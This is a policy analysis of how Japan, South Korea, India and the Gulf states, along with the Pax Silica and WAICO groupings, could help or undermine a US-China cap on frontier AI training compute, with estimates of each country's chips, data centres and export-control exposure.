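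Stockpiles can delay the effect of a ban on new machines. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stored enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+. But without ASML's maintenance, Chinese factories would begin to produce fewer usable chips within 12 to 18 months. A ban on servicing would therefore hurt a chipmaking country sooner.

An outsider that wanted to train only one model could use AI chips it already owned, which can work for years and need far less maintenance than lithography machines. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a hundredfold shortfall in computing power would close in about 4.2 years, less than half the time China seems to need to develop an EUV machine. The cap could therefore fail even if the lithography chokepoint held throughout that period. The chokepoint would be more useful for enforcing an access restriction, because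 outsiders would have to keep buying better chips to stay close to leaders who were still advancing.

### Japan's model, chip factory and stake in OpenAI

Japan's main state-backed model project is Noetra, selected by NEDO, the government's industrial technology agency. Noetra has 44 investors, and its participants include Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda. It is developing models for robots and other machines that work in the physical world, and plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin processors, according to Brookings.

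Noetra's purpose is industrial, but its cluster would be big enough to train a large general-purpose model. Rubin processors are several times faster than H100s, and 27,500 of them would perform 10^26 operations in under three months even at half an H100's rated speed. Inspectors would have to watch what Noetra trained, because its stated aims would not limit what the machines could do. An American company supplies all of these chips, so Washington could stop further deliveries.

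The Japanese government's ABCI 3.0 system has run 6,128 Nvidia H200 processors since January 2025. SoftBank has been converting part of a former Sharp display factory near Osaka into a data centre with a planned initial capacity of about 150 megawatts.

Rapidus is Japan's attempt to make advanced chips itself. Eight large companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, backed its launch in 2022, and by late 2025 the government had planned about ¥2.9 trillion in support. In July 2025 Rapidus announced that its Hokkaido factory had made working 2-nanometre transistors, and it plans mass production in 2027. If it keeps to that schedule, it will have taken five years to start mass production, even with IBM's technology and access to ASML's machines.

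Rapidus aims to give Japan a secure supply of advanced chips, since the country's other factories make older kinds, but a small part of its output would be enough for a frontier training run. A wafer holds about 60 processors the size of an H100. If half of them worked, about 430 wafers would yield the 12,800 processors needed to perform 10^26 operations in three months at H100 speed. Rapidus plans to start at about 6,000 wafers a month. If only one processor in ten worked in early production, making the same number would take about a third of a month's output. Someone would still have to design the processor and find memory and packaging for it.

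SoftBank also owns part of OpenAI, an American frontier developer. It held about 11 percent at the end of 2025 and agreed early in 2026 to invest another $30 billion, which it expected would raise its stake to about 13 percent. The stake would not secure Japan's access to OpenAI's models, because an order like the one Anthropic received in June would apply regardless of who owned the shares. But it does give Japan's best-known AI investor a reason to oppose a cap, because OpenAI's value depends on expectations of better models.

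### South Korea's competition for a national model

South Korea is trying to follow the frontier more closely. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams for the Sovereign AI Foundation Model project, a publicly supported competition to build models with at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's best. In January 2026 the ministry kept the teams of LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage and eliminated those of Naver and NC AI. Naver's model had reused a component from a Chinese model, which counted against its claim to be original. The ministry later added a fourth team, Motif Technologies.

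Because a team cannot win by adapting somebody else's model, the competition is useful evidence of what South Korea can do. SK Telecom's entry has 519 billion parameters, fewer than DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. If SK Telecom used similar methods, its training run probably exceeded the ceiling in the MIRI draft treaty but stayed far below 10^26 operations.

According to ministry figures reported by Brookings, Epoch AI's list of notable models includes four South Korean models from the first half of 2026. For 2025, the ministry counts 59 notable models from the United States, 35 from China and eight from South Korea. These counts depend heavily on which models qualify. Akimitsu used a different selection of Epoch AI's data and put China ahead of the United States. The ministry is also judging its own programme. Brookings says that South Korean models are not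 as good as the best American and Chinese ones, but considers the results striking given the difference in resources.

South Korea has ordered enough processors for a training run the size of Grok 4's. In October 2025 Nvidia announced plans to supply more than 260,000 to the government, Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver, with about 50,000 for the government. A national computing centre in Haenam is due to open in 2028 with about 15,000 processors. If the government had all 50,000 of its processors and used them on one model at half speed, the run would take three or four months. But deliveries will take years, and the government also plans to share the machines among companies and universities.

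Meeting the 95 percent target would give most customers a good substitute, which would weaken an access restriction. South Korea could also plausibly be the first country to exceed a cap set at today's frontier, since a country that normally follows the leaders closely would catch up soon after they stopped.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, an attempt to bring the chip suppliers into one group and coordinate supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and models. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration at the launch. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to *pax silica timeline* (2026) by ITIF, a Washington think tank, though Brookings counts 24.

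The Netherlands signed the Pax Silica declaration on 23 June 2026, the same week it was lobbying Washington against the MATCH Act (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). The EU followed, although France had at first opposed joining. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents signing as a way to strengthen supply chains and create opportunities for European business.

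The *Pax Silica Declaration*, the initiative's founding text, commits its signatories to little and contains no penalties. They "encourage" partnerships, "seek" solutions, "intend" to strengthen cooperation and will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean notes that critics call the initiative non-binding, unfocused and too centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

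On 15 November 2026 the seven founding countries and three later participants (India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates) signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) includes the full declaration and the State Department's summary.

The signatories call it "a shared endeavor" to protect "sensitive technologies" and the critical infrastructure behind AI supply chains, such as ports, energy systems and data networks. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials and knowledge that would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. This definition is broad enough to include a frontier model's weights as well as a lithography machine, but the text does not list items or name any hostile actor.

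The declaration also promises working groups. The State Department proposes five, on policies that favour innovation, AI adoption, supply chains, secure supply chain hubs, and AI security. Officials discussed what the groups could deliver within six months, according to *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM. The six months would end around May 2027.

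The San Francisco Declaration does not require its signatories to restrict anything. They "affirm" principles and "declare" a common understanding, but the text contains no export rules, inspections or penalties. Guancha's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times, notes that the declaration also creates no common list of controlled technologies and no legally binding system of export controls against China.

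The Netherlands and Taiwan were not among the ten signatories, so the declaration covered South Korean memory and Japanese materials but not ASML's machines or TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Guancha reported that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign later that week.

Washington has put more pressure on its partners outside the text. A draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August, calls signing Pax Silica a commitment rather than a membership subscription and says countries cannot combine it with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter does not name China, and Brookings observes that the wording could also cover a group that Japan, South Korea and Europe formed for themselves, which might matter more to Tokyo and Seoul than a choice between Washington and Beijing.

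### The organisation in Shanghai

The letter was mainly referring to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founding members include China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. Of these six, only China controls a chokepoint in the supply chain for AI chips.

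WAICO is an intergovernmental organisation with a founding agreement and a headquarters, so it has a firmer legal form than Pax Silica. Its published aims, to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, are very general. Xi Jinping presents it as China's answer to the call of the "Global South", the world's poorer countries. The official Chinese accounts mention no duty to restrict models or chips. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the opening and said that a "handful of countries" could not govern AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). That principle would make it awkward for China, as host, to plan a limit with the US alone.

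China objects to the American group in similar terms. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said there should be no "forming exclusive groupings" in AI (quoted in Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*).

### Whether two blocs would make a joint limit easier

In Barnett's hopeful view, the United States and China could each bring their own partners into an agreement. Together, the two groups have about fifty members. Pax Silica already includes most of the states that control chip chokepoints, and its signatories have said that it is important to cooperate on enforcing one another's technology rules. If Washington and Beijing signed an agreement, the State Department could ask these governments to help track chips instead of starting with fifty separate negotiations.

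Japan and South Korea joined Pax Silica partly to reduce their dependence on China, but a joint US-China limit might require them to accept Chinese inspectors in their data centres. China has promised WAICO's members AI as a public good for everyone, and the United States has promised its trusted partners access. Restricting access would break both promises, but a cap would not have to.

Neither the United States nor China controls the other members of its group. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica but is still fighting the MATCH Act. Russia has its own nuclear weapons and would not stop training a model simply because Beijing asked. Canada, where Cohere trains its models, was outside the American group when Bean described it. American pressure on countries such as Kazakhstan to choose one group would also reduce the already small number of governments with ties to both.

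The blocs would probably make a limit easier to keep in its first years, while supply was still concentrated, and harder to keep later. Pax Silica aims partly to expand production capacity in the participating countries, according to ITIF. If five companies in five countries each held a fifth of the advanced packaging market, the market's concentration index would fall from 8,100 to 2,000. Customers would be much safer from a cut-off, but an outsider that wanted chips for a forbidden training run would need only one of the five governments to allow the sale.

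## India

India signed the San Francisco Declaration alongside Japan and South Korea in November 2026, but it makes none of the scarce parts of an AI chip and has no model near the frontier. It has 1.4 billion people, a very large software workforce and a long history of refusing to take sides. If the US and China agreed to a limit, for some years they would have to deal with India more as a customer and a critic than as a rival developer.

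### What the IndiaAI Mission has paid for

The government approved the IndiaAI Mission, its main AI programme, in March 2024 with 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.1 billion) over five years. It has spent far less than planned. Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026) reports that the mission spent 193 million rupees in its first financial year and that ministers cut its second-year budget from 20 billion to 8 billion. Even if the mission spends all of the 10 billion allotted for its third year, it will have spent under 18 percent of its five-year budget after three years.

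The largest share goes to computing. The mission pays private providers to rent out their chips cheaply, at about 65 rupees (70 US cents) an hour, and by June 2026 they had made more than 45,000 available. These chips are of various makes and spread among 15 providers. If they were all H100s in one building, running at half their rated speed, they would perform 10^26 operations in about seven weeks. The Delhi company E2E Networks runs what it calls India's largest cluster of Nvidia H200s, with 2,048 chips, according to The Core. At half its rated speed, that cluster would take about three years to perform the same number of operations.

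Financial Express also cites a report that nearly 80 percent of the mission's chips are unused. If that is right, a lack of chips is not yet holding India back. Few Indian start-ups train models, and together they raised only $1.3 billion last year, 0.6 percent of the world's private equity and venture funding.

The government has chosen to support 20 proposals for Indian models, 12 for large multimodal models and eight for small language models, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The best known comes from Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up. Sarvam adapted its previous model from one of Mistral's, but it trained its 105-billion-parameter model from scratch in India on the mission's chips and published the weights in February 2026.

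Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gives Sarvam 105B a score of 18 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 27 for Mistral Small 4 and 33 for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which is about the same size. Sarvam 105B did better on some tasks that require several actions, but badly on a test that penalises wrong answers, because it usually gives a wrong answer rather than declining to answer. The index has changed since April, so the 18 is not strictly comparable with the 38 that Mistral Large 4 scored in October. Sarvam released an improved version in November, but Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam* page lists no score for the company's models on the current index.

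Compute allocations are a better guide than scores to what India could attempt. In 2025 the government gave Sarvam the use of 4,096 H100s for six months. Running at half speed for that time, the chips could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations, which is above the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, though the finished model probably used only part of that. Another start-up, Socket AI, trained its 26-billion-parameter EKA-1 model on 7.5 trillion tokens (fragments of text). Training usually takes about six operations per parameter for each token. If all of EKA-1's parameters work on every token, the run took about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, slightly more than the MIRI draft treaty would allow anyone.

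### Data centres and who controls them

India's data-centre capacity grew from about 375 megawatts in 2020 to nearly 1,800 in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *The great compute buildout*. S&P Global's *How Indian states are reshaping the data center landscape* (2026) reports that the government expects 26,300 megawatts by 2031–32. Boston Consulting Group forecasts only 6,000 to 8,000 megawatts by 2030.

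Companies have pledged more than $300 billion for Indian data centres over the past year, according to Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?*. The largest pledges came from two Indian conglomerates in February 2026, when Reliance promised about $110 billion and Adani about $100 billion, both spread over many years. Among American companies, Amazon plans to invest over $21 billion by 2030, Microsoft has committed $20.5 billion, and Google is spending $15 billion on a site in Visakhapatnam. The government has offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 if they serve global customers from India.

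India already has enough capacity, in theory, for a frontier training run. Mistral's planned French site, which could perform 10^26 operations in two or three months, needs 44 megawatts, about 2 percent of what India has. India can generate power cheaply but has trouble delivering it. According to Rhodium Group, it wasted 11 percent of its solar output in the second quarter of 2026 because the grid could not carry it.

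The larger problem is control over India's computing capacity. According to Rhodium Group figures quoted in Financial Express, the big cloud companies lease out roughly 60 percent of Indian capacity, while data centres used only by Indian organisations account for less than 13 percent. The Core describes the Indian firms that lease space to these companies as, in effect, property and power companies, because the American tenant controls the software, the prices and the customers. The government's DigiLocker app, in which Indians keep official documents, also runs on Amazon's cloud. In Business Today's *Sarvam AI targets global inference players with Token Factory*, Sarvam co-founder Pratyush Kumar says that India consumes a few trillion tokens a day and imports most of them.

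New Delhi could therefore seize many advanced chips in a crisis, but American companies could lock it out of most of them within hours.

### A partner without a treaty

The United States stopped South Korea's nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s partly by threatening to reconsider their alliance. It cannot make that threat to India, which has its own nuclear weapons and no defence treaty with the United States. Economic pressure on India has only partly worked. In August 2025 the United States raised tariffs on many Indian goods to 50 percent, partly because India was buying Russian oil, but India kept buying it.

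India has also turned down international rules that other countries wrote. It refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it has stayed out of the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, partly because it did not help draft it. India would have similar objections to a limit on frontier AI that Washington and Beijing drew up alone, since the limit would favour the two leaders and India would have had no say in it.

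India is still not neutral. According to CFR's *India as a Democratic Tech Power in the Liberal International Order*, Indian officials looked to Washington and Brussels for examples to follow in a data privacy law, and New Delhi is still weighing the risks and benefits of that alignment.

The government set out its ambitions at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Earlier summits in the series had started from the dangers of frontier AI. By New Delhi the main theme was adoption and development, according to the Carnegie Endowment, which notes that this was the first summit hosted by a country in the Global South. Rajagopalan, in *India's AI Wedding Buffet*, interprets the government's aim as being "spoken of in the same breath as the US and China" within a decade. *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), which the government's press office, PIB, issued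 during the summit, says India's rise as a digital power depends on building its own AI systems. India also joined Pax Silica at the summit.

The IndiaAI Mission allocates 0.2 percent of its budget to "Safe and Trusted AI", which suggests that the government gives safety little weight. An argument for a cap based on the danger of superintelligence would probably be less persuasive in New Delhi than in Brussels.

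In India's first official response to the June cut-off, a senior official said the government would raise the matter with Washington (Das and Aryan, *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI*, 2026). India had just gained access to Anthropic's cyber-defence programme, and days earlier its largest IT company, Tata Consultancy Services, had announced 50,000 Claude licences for its staff. Tejasvi Surya, a member of parliament from the ruling party, was blunter than the official, saying there was "simply no alternative to building sovereign AI capability" (Prokerala, *US AI curbs show need for India's sovereign AI*, 2026).

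### Joining for access

The government could accept a US-China limit in return for assured access to the leaders' models. This option requires less capacity than India's others. It mostly needs chips to run models and engineers to install them, and India has plenty of engineers. Its IT companies already install AI in large businesses around the world, so they would profit from selling American systems. In late November S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in the IT ministry, said the government was working on subsidies for running models as well as for training them.

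Krishnan also said he expected little harm from Washington's latest chip rules because India "is seen as a trusted partner", according to NDTV's *No Misuse Of IndiaAI Support By Sarvam AI*. The rules add licensing requirements for five countries, and India is not one of them. Rhodium Group expects New Delhi to ask, in return for closer alignment, for reliable access to frontier models, stable tariffs and a strategic role in the allies' production.

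Pax Silica is only weak evidence that India would sign a binding limit, because its texts are not binding. Much would depend on the terms. A cap of 10^26 operations would forbid nothing that India is known to have done, while the MIRI ceiling would forbid the larger models that Sarvam is working on and successors to EKA-1. Agreeing on inspections would be even harder. Chinese and Indian soldiers fought on their disputed border in 2020, and India has since banned hundreds of Chinese apps, including TikTok. An Indian government would be very unlikely to let Chinese officials inspect its data centres, but it might accept inspectors from the UN or from a body on which India had a vote.

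Critics at home would accuse the government of giving up India's future in exchange for a subscription to foreign AI. *The silicon shackle*, a column in The Pioneer, already warns that Pax Silica could make India like a tenant farmer on American land.

### Staying out with open-weight models

India could also refuse to sign and build on models that anyone can download. Indian companies have already begun to use such models. In November Sarvam launched Token Factory, a service that runs open-weight models for Indian companies, including the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. Critics asked why a company with public support was selling foreign models, and Sarvam replied that it had bought the chips for the service privately, according to CIOL's *Sarvam AI Defends Foreign Model Hosting, Says Token Factory Uses Private GPU* (2026). Krishnan defended the company and said that the government used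 open-weight models itself because the data then stays in the country. In June Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, had urged the government to steer Indian organisations towards smaller Indian and Chinese models rather than spend tens of billions of dollars on a frontier one (The Indian Express' *Anthropic halts access to new AI models after US order* (2026)).

Running such models takes a few thousand chips, and adapting them takes fewer. But Financial Express' *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate* cites experts who estimate that reaching the frontier would take an investment of tens of billions of dollars, at least ten times the mission's whole budget.

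Under a cap, India could instead wait for better algorithms to make up for its lack of compute. Sarvam's six-month allocation is about a sixteenth of the compute used for Grok 4. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year and India's compute never grew, that gap would close in about 2.5 years. The frontier has advanced since Grok 4, and if it now takes ten times the compute, the wait would be 4.6 years. These figures assume that Indian researchers can use compute as well as xAI's, and a score of 18 suggests that they cannot yet.

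A refusal would put India's chip supply at risk. Krishnan points out that the mission has never relied on Nvidia alone and also offers AMD chips and Google's TPUs, but all three companies are American, and one Commerce Department order could stop their supply. India has approved 12 domestic semiconductor projects. The most ambitious factory, Tata's at Dholera, is due to make 28-nanometre and older chips, which are far too coarse for modern AI accelerators, and making finer ones would require ASML's machines. India could also lose its supply of new Chinese models if Beijing agreed to stop open releases. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, reports that Chinese developers already fear an American ban on their models.

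### The swing-state argument

Many Indian strategists would rather not choose between the United States and China. In Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states*, the investor Anirudh Suri argues that middle powers with credible AI capabilities could threaten to switch to open-weight models or European chip designs if Washington withheld frontier models or chips. Because both superpowers want large markets, he says, these countries could also demand local data centres, shared model weights and training for engineers in return for access. He proposes that they do this in small groups, and his main example is India, France and Japan.

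India can offer computing capacity to both American and Chinese AI companies, and a large market to the Americans. ChatGPT has more than 100 million Indian users, about a tenth of its total, according to Mint. American companies are short of computing capacity, and India is building more than it uses. Chinese developers are short of it too, and Rhodium Group expects them to want to rent India's surplus. The American rules of November limit such rentals. Above a threshold equal to roughly 2,500 H100s, a data centre that serves Chinese companies needs Washington's authorisation to receive advanced American chips, according to Barik's *Why US is tightening AI chip restrictions amid the Nvidia-China controversy*.

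The swing-state argument is also weakest for chips, because India can credibly threaten to switch only if it has another supplier. India can quickly replace an American model with a Chinese one, but the Chinese model will still run on American processors. European-designed chips would still have to be made in Taiwan or South Korea. China makes AI chips, but not enough for its own companies, and India would lose its standing as a trusted partner if it bought them. Beijing can also put pressure on India, because Indian manufacturers depend on Chinese inputs. Rhodium Group reports that Beijing is already obstructing India's efforts to diversify.

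The argument also depends on the two superpowers being rivals. Earlier in 2026, during Trump's visit to Beijing, Washington reportedly cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten Chinese firms. ORF Middle East observed that countries that had made sacrifices to align with Washington, including India, might reasonably ask what they had gained. A joint limit on frontier AI would be a much larger step toward cooperation than those sales. If neither power would sell India a frontier model, India could not play one off against the other. It would have more to gain by bargaining before the agreement was signed, while each power still wanted India on its side in case the talks failed.

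### Market and legitimacy

India is unlikely to be the first country outside the agreement to train a model above a cap. South Korea and France have better models, and France's Mistral has raised far more money than India's Sarvam. India's influence over the next few years comes from what it could refuse to buy or endorse.

India's refusal to endorse an agreement would embarrass Beijing in particular, because China wants the Global South on its side. But that may not be enough to end the agreement, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted more than fifty years without India.

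India's market matters more, at least to an access restriction. A developer outside the US and China needs customers to pay for its next model, and India could supply hundreds of millions of them. They would not be rich. OpenAI gave Indians a free year of its cheapest paid plan from November 2025, which suggests that it values them more as future customers than for what they pay today. Still, India already runs foreign open-weight models on its own machines, and it could do the same with models from Mistral or a South Korean company, and pay for them. A restriction that shut out India would give those developers a market with more people than Europe, where the US and Chinese governments had blocked their own companies from competing.

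## The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have plenty of money and energy but few AI researchers, and they make no advanced chips. American companies are helping them build data centres big enough to train frontier models, with chips that the US government licenses for export. A US-China limit would depend partly on how long the US could control the use of those data centres.

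### Money, electricity and data centres

Gulf sovereign wealth funds, which invest their states' savings, put more than $23 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi fund, invested $12.9 billion of that, the most of any sovereign fund, according to an essay by Bilal Baloch for the Atlantic Council (2026). If the Gulf funds kept up their combined 2025 rate for four years, they could pay for a little under a fifth of the joint frontier effort that Leicht estimated would cost $500 billion.

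Both countries can generate cheap electricity from gas and sunlight, and the UAE also has four nuclear reactors that can produce about 5,600 megawatts in total. The UAE's largest AI project, the planned 5,000-megawatt UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, would need nearly as much. The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project with American partners. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest such deployment outside the United States.

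The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion cluster. According to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026), its first 200 megawatts had still not started up in late October.

| Project | Stage in autumn 2026 | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's data centres, UAE | Running | Chips equal to about 7,000 H100s in late 2025 |
| Stargate UAE, first stage | Due by the end of 2026 | 200 megawatts |
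| Stargate UAE, complete | Under construction | 1,000 megawatts |
| UAE-US AI Campus | Plan under revision | 5,000 megawatts |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Target for 2030, set in 2025 | 1,900 megawatts |

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund launched Humain, the kingdom's main AI company, in May 2025. Its first order from Nvidia was for 18,000 processors, and it later agreed to build a 500-megawatt data centre with Elon Musk's xAI. Humain has announced far more capacity than it has built.

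The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE could run about 63,000 chips, assuming as many chips per megawatt as Mistral plans for its French site. Together, those chips would perform 10^26 operations in two or three weeks, and could repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's in under three months. The UAE could soon have enough chips to exceed a cap set at the 2025 frontier, if someone used all of them to train one model.

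The war with Iran has made the Gulf riskier for data centres. Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces warned in a video that Stargate UAE was a potential target, and showed a map of the site. It is near an air base that hosts American troops.

*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) says the Emirati authorities will probably spread most of the planned data center campus across the country. They are also considering underground buildings and air defences, and may put the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. The first stage is expected to go ahead at its current site, with more protection. G42 says the work is progressing as planned.

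These changes would make a cap harder to enforce. Interceptors and blast-resistant concrete that protect a data centre from Iran would also protect it from the military strikes described in the MIRI draft. Inspectors would have more sites to visit too.

### Models from Abu Dhabi

The Technology Innovation Institute, a state research body in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B in September 2023. The model scored 68.74 on a leaderboard of open models run by the American company Hugging Face, just ahead of Meta's Llama 2 at 67.35. The institute trained the model's 180 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens, using chips rented from Amazon. At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, nearly four times the ceiling in the MIRI draft.

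Abu Dhabi has since lost that position, and CNAS lists the UAE among the countries that have built a national model on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. One is K2 Think, which Abu Dhabi's AI university, MBZUAI, released with G42 in 2025. The UAE has agreed to cut its AI ties with China, but that would not remove Chinese weights its researchers have already downloaded.

Gulf developers may compete best in Arabic. More than 400 million people speak it natively, but it makes up only about 0.6 percent of the training data in leading models, according to Baloch. The Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon Arabic on text written by Arabic speakers, while most multilingual models rely heavily on machine translation. If the leaders restricted access to their models, a model like Falcon Arabic could win customers in the region even if it was weaker overall.

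### American conditions on chips

In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors. For the UAE, the approval depended on security assurances and on a "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of safeguards under joint Emirati and American oversight, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026). The first chips arrived in May 2026. The full 35,000 would use a little over half of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts.

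The UAE also promised to invest in American data centres and, The Straits Times reports, to end its AI ties with China. Its ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said in May that his country was "all in on American tech" and "not hedging" (Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026)).

The UAE soon got better terms. In July the Commerce Department opened the way for the Emirati government to obtain AI chips and other sensitive technology without a licence (Hawkins 2026, *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*). Washington made the change to recognise the two countries' defence partnership, according to *US to ‘significantly upgrade’ UAE’s export status in recognition of defence partnership* (Combs 2026).

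The November 2026 rule may have reversed some of this. The law firm Holland & Knight reads it as requiring a licence for advanced chips going to the UAE, unless the transaction involves only preapproved entities (*Controls In The Cloud* (2026)). The rule's summary does not mention the UAE and names five other countries as new licence destinations. Another firm, Morrison Foerster, says the rule also restores licensing for three existing country groups (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). One of these, Country Group D:4, has long included Saudi Arabia, so Humain probably still needs approval for its chips.

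### The rule of November 2026

Washington's older controls applied to chip shipments, so a Chinese company could get round them by renting the same chips in a foreign data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, announced a rule against this on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the National Security Council and the Treasury wrote the rule.

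The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers foreign data centres that "remotely supply significant volumes of compute" to companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo, including China. A subsidiary elsewhere counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. Anyone who knowingly exports advanced chips to such a data centre, "wherever located", needs a licence, and officials will review applications case by case.

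A volume is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance. For an H100, this measure is its speed in trillions of 16-bit operations a second, multiplied by 16:

989 × 16 = 15,824

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) also puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. Barik's figure of roughly 2,500 would fit Nvidia's older A100 better. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 758 H100s would take about 15 days to reach the MIRI ceiling of 10^24 operations and more than four years to reach 10^26. A Chinese company can therefore still rent, without a licence, enough chips to break a low cap, but not one set at the frontier.

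The threshold can apply to several data centres together if they are linked and work as a single pool. Spreading the Abu Dhabi campus across the country would therefore not give each site its own allowance. The control also covers a non-Chinese company that rents the chips to train models for a Chinese one, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a data centre will not provide enough information about its customers, the exporter is presumed to know of a prohibited use.

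The rule also affects chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts selling significant compute to Chinese companies after the chips arrive, its owner, its operator or the "other party making the transfer" must get a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Chips used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, are exempt.

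The Commerce Department also threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. The UAE could lose the higher status it gained only in July.

This control depends on where a customer is headquartered, not on the size of the model it trains, so an Emirati company could train a model of any size at Stargate UAE without triggering it. Washington could use the same customer checks to police a cap if it added a limit on training runs. But it would be asking Beijing to help enforce a system that Washington built to keep chips from Chinese companies.

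### Who could stop what at Stargate UAE

Control of a data centre can be split between the state where it stands, the firm that operates it, the firm that owns the chips and the government that licenses their export. G42 is building Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. The November 2025 approval named G42 as a buyer, so G42 presumably owns at least some of the chips.

| Party | What it could stop | What it could not do alone |
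|---|---|---|
| UAE government, as host | Electricity, staff visas and entry to the site | Obtain new chips or the leaders' latest models |
| OpenAI and Oracle, as operators | Customer accounts, software support and access to OpenAI's models | Keep the site open or take the machines home |
| G42, as builder and chip buyer | Leases, further purchases and the use of its own chips | Provide significant compute to Chinese companies without an American licence |
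| US government, as licensor | New chips, and the services of OpenAI and Oracle | Switch off the chips without the operators' help |

The four parties form two sides. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, so a serious dispute between G42 and its government is unlikely. On the other side, OpenAI and Oracle must obey American orders, as Anthropic did in June.

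Washington could therefore enforce an access restriction at this site within hours, by telling two American companies to stop serving foreigners. Enforcing a cap could be harder. Nvidia says its chips have no kill switch, so if the Emirati government seized the site, it could keep the machines running as long as it had people who knew how. A run of 10^26 operations would take two or three weeks, which is very little time for sanctions to work.

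Seizing the machines would be an extraordinary step for a country that relies on American forces based nearby, and most of the engineers would probably leave. Seizure is a more serious possibility under a permanent agreement than in the next few years, because the machines would still be there if relations with Washington worsened.

Washington could also weaken its own position by restricting American companies' data centres abroad. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that Trump has talked about possible restrictions, though it is unclear what policy might follow. If he ordered OpenAI and Oracle to leave Abu Dhabi, Washington would lose the two companies at the site that it can command directly.

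### How the Gulf could weaken a limit

The Gulf would be an obvious destination for engineers who lost their jobs because of a cap. The UAE does not tax salaries, and about nine in ten of its residents are foreigners. MBZUAI's president, Eric Xing, came from Carnegie Mellon University. If Chinese researchers founded a company in Abu Dhabi with Emirati money, the November rule would probably not cover it, because its headquarters would be outside China, unless people in China still controlled it or it trained models for a Chinese company. The rule does not apply to former employees of American laboratories.

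These newcomers would bring the expertise that the Gulf lacks. Baloch thinks a shortage of talent is what most limits the region's AI, and expects it to take a generation to build deep research capacity there. But the newcomers would be training on American chips, and Washington could forbid that in its next licence. The June order, which went by nationality, showed that US restrictions need not depend on where a company is based. Foreign staff can also leave easily, and Iranian missiles give them a reason to do so.

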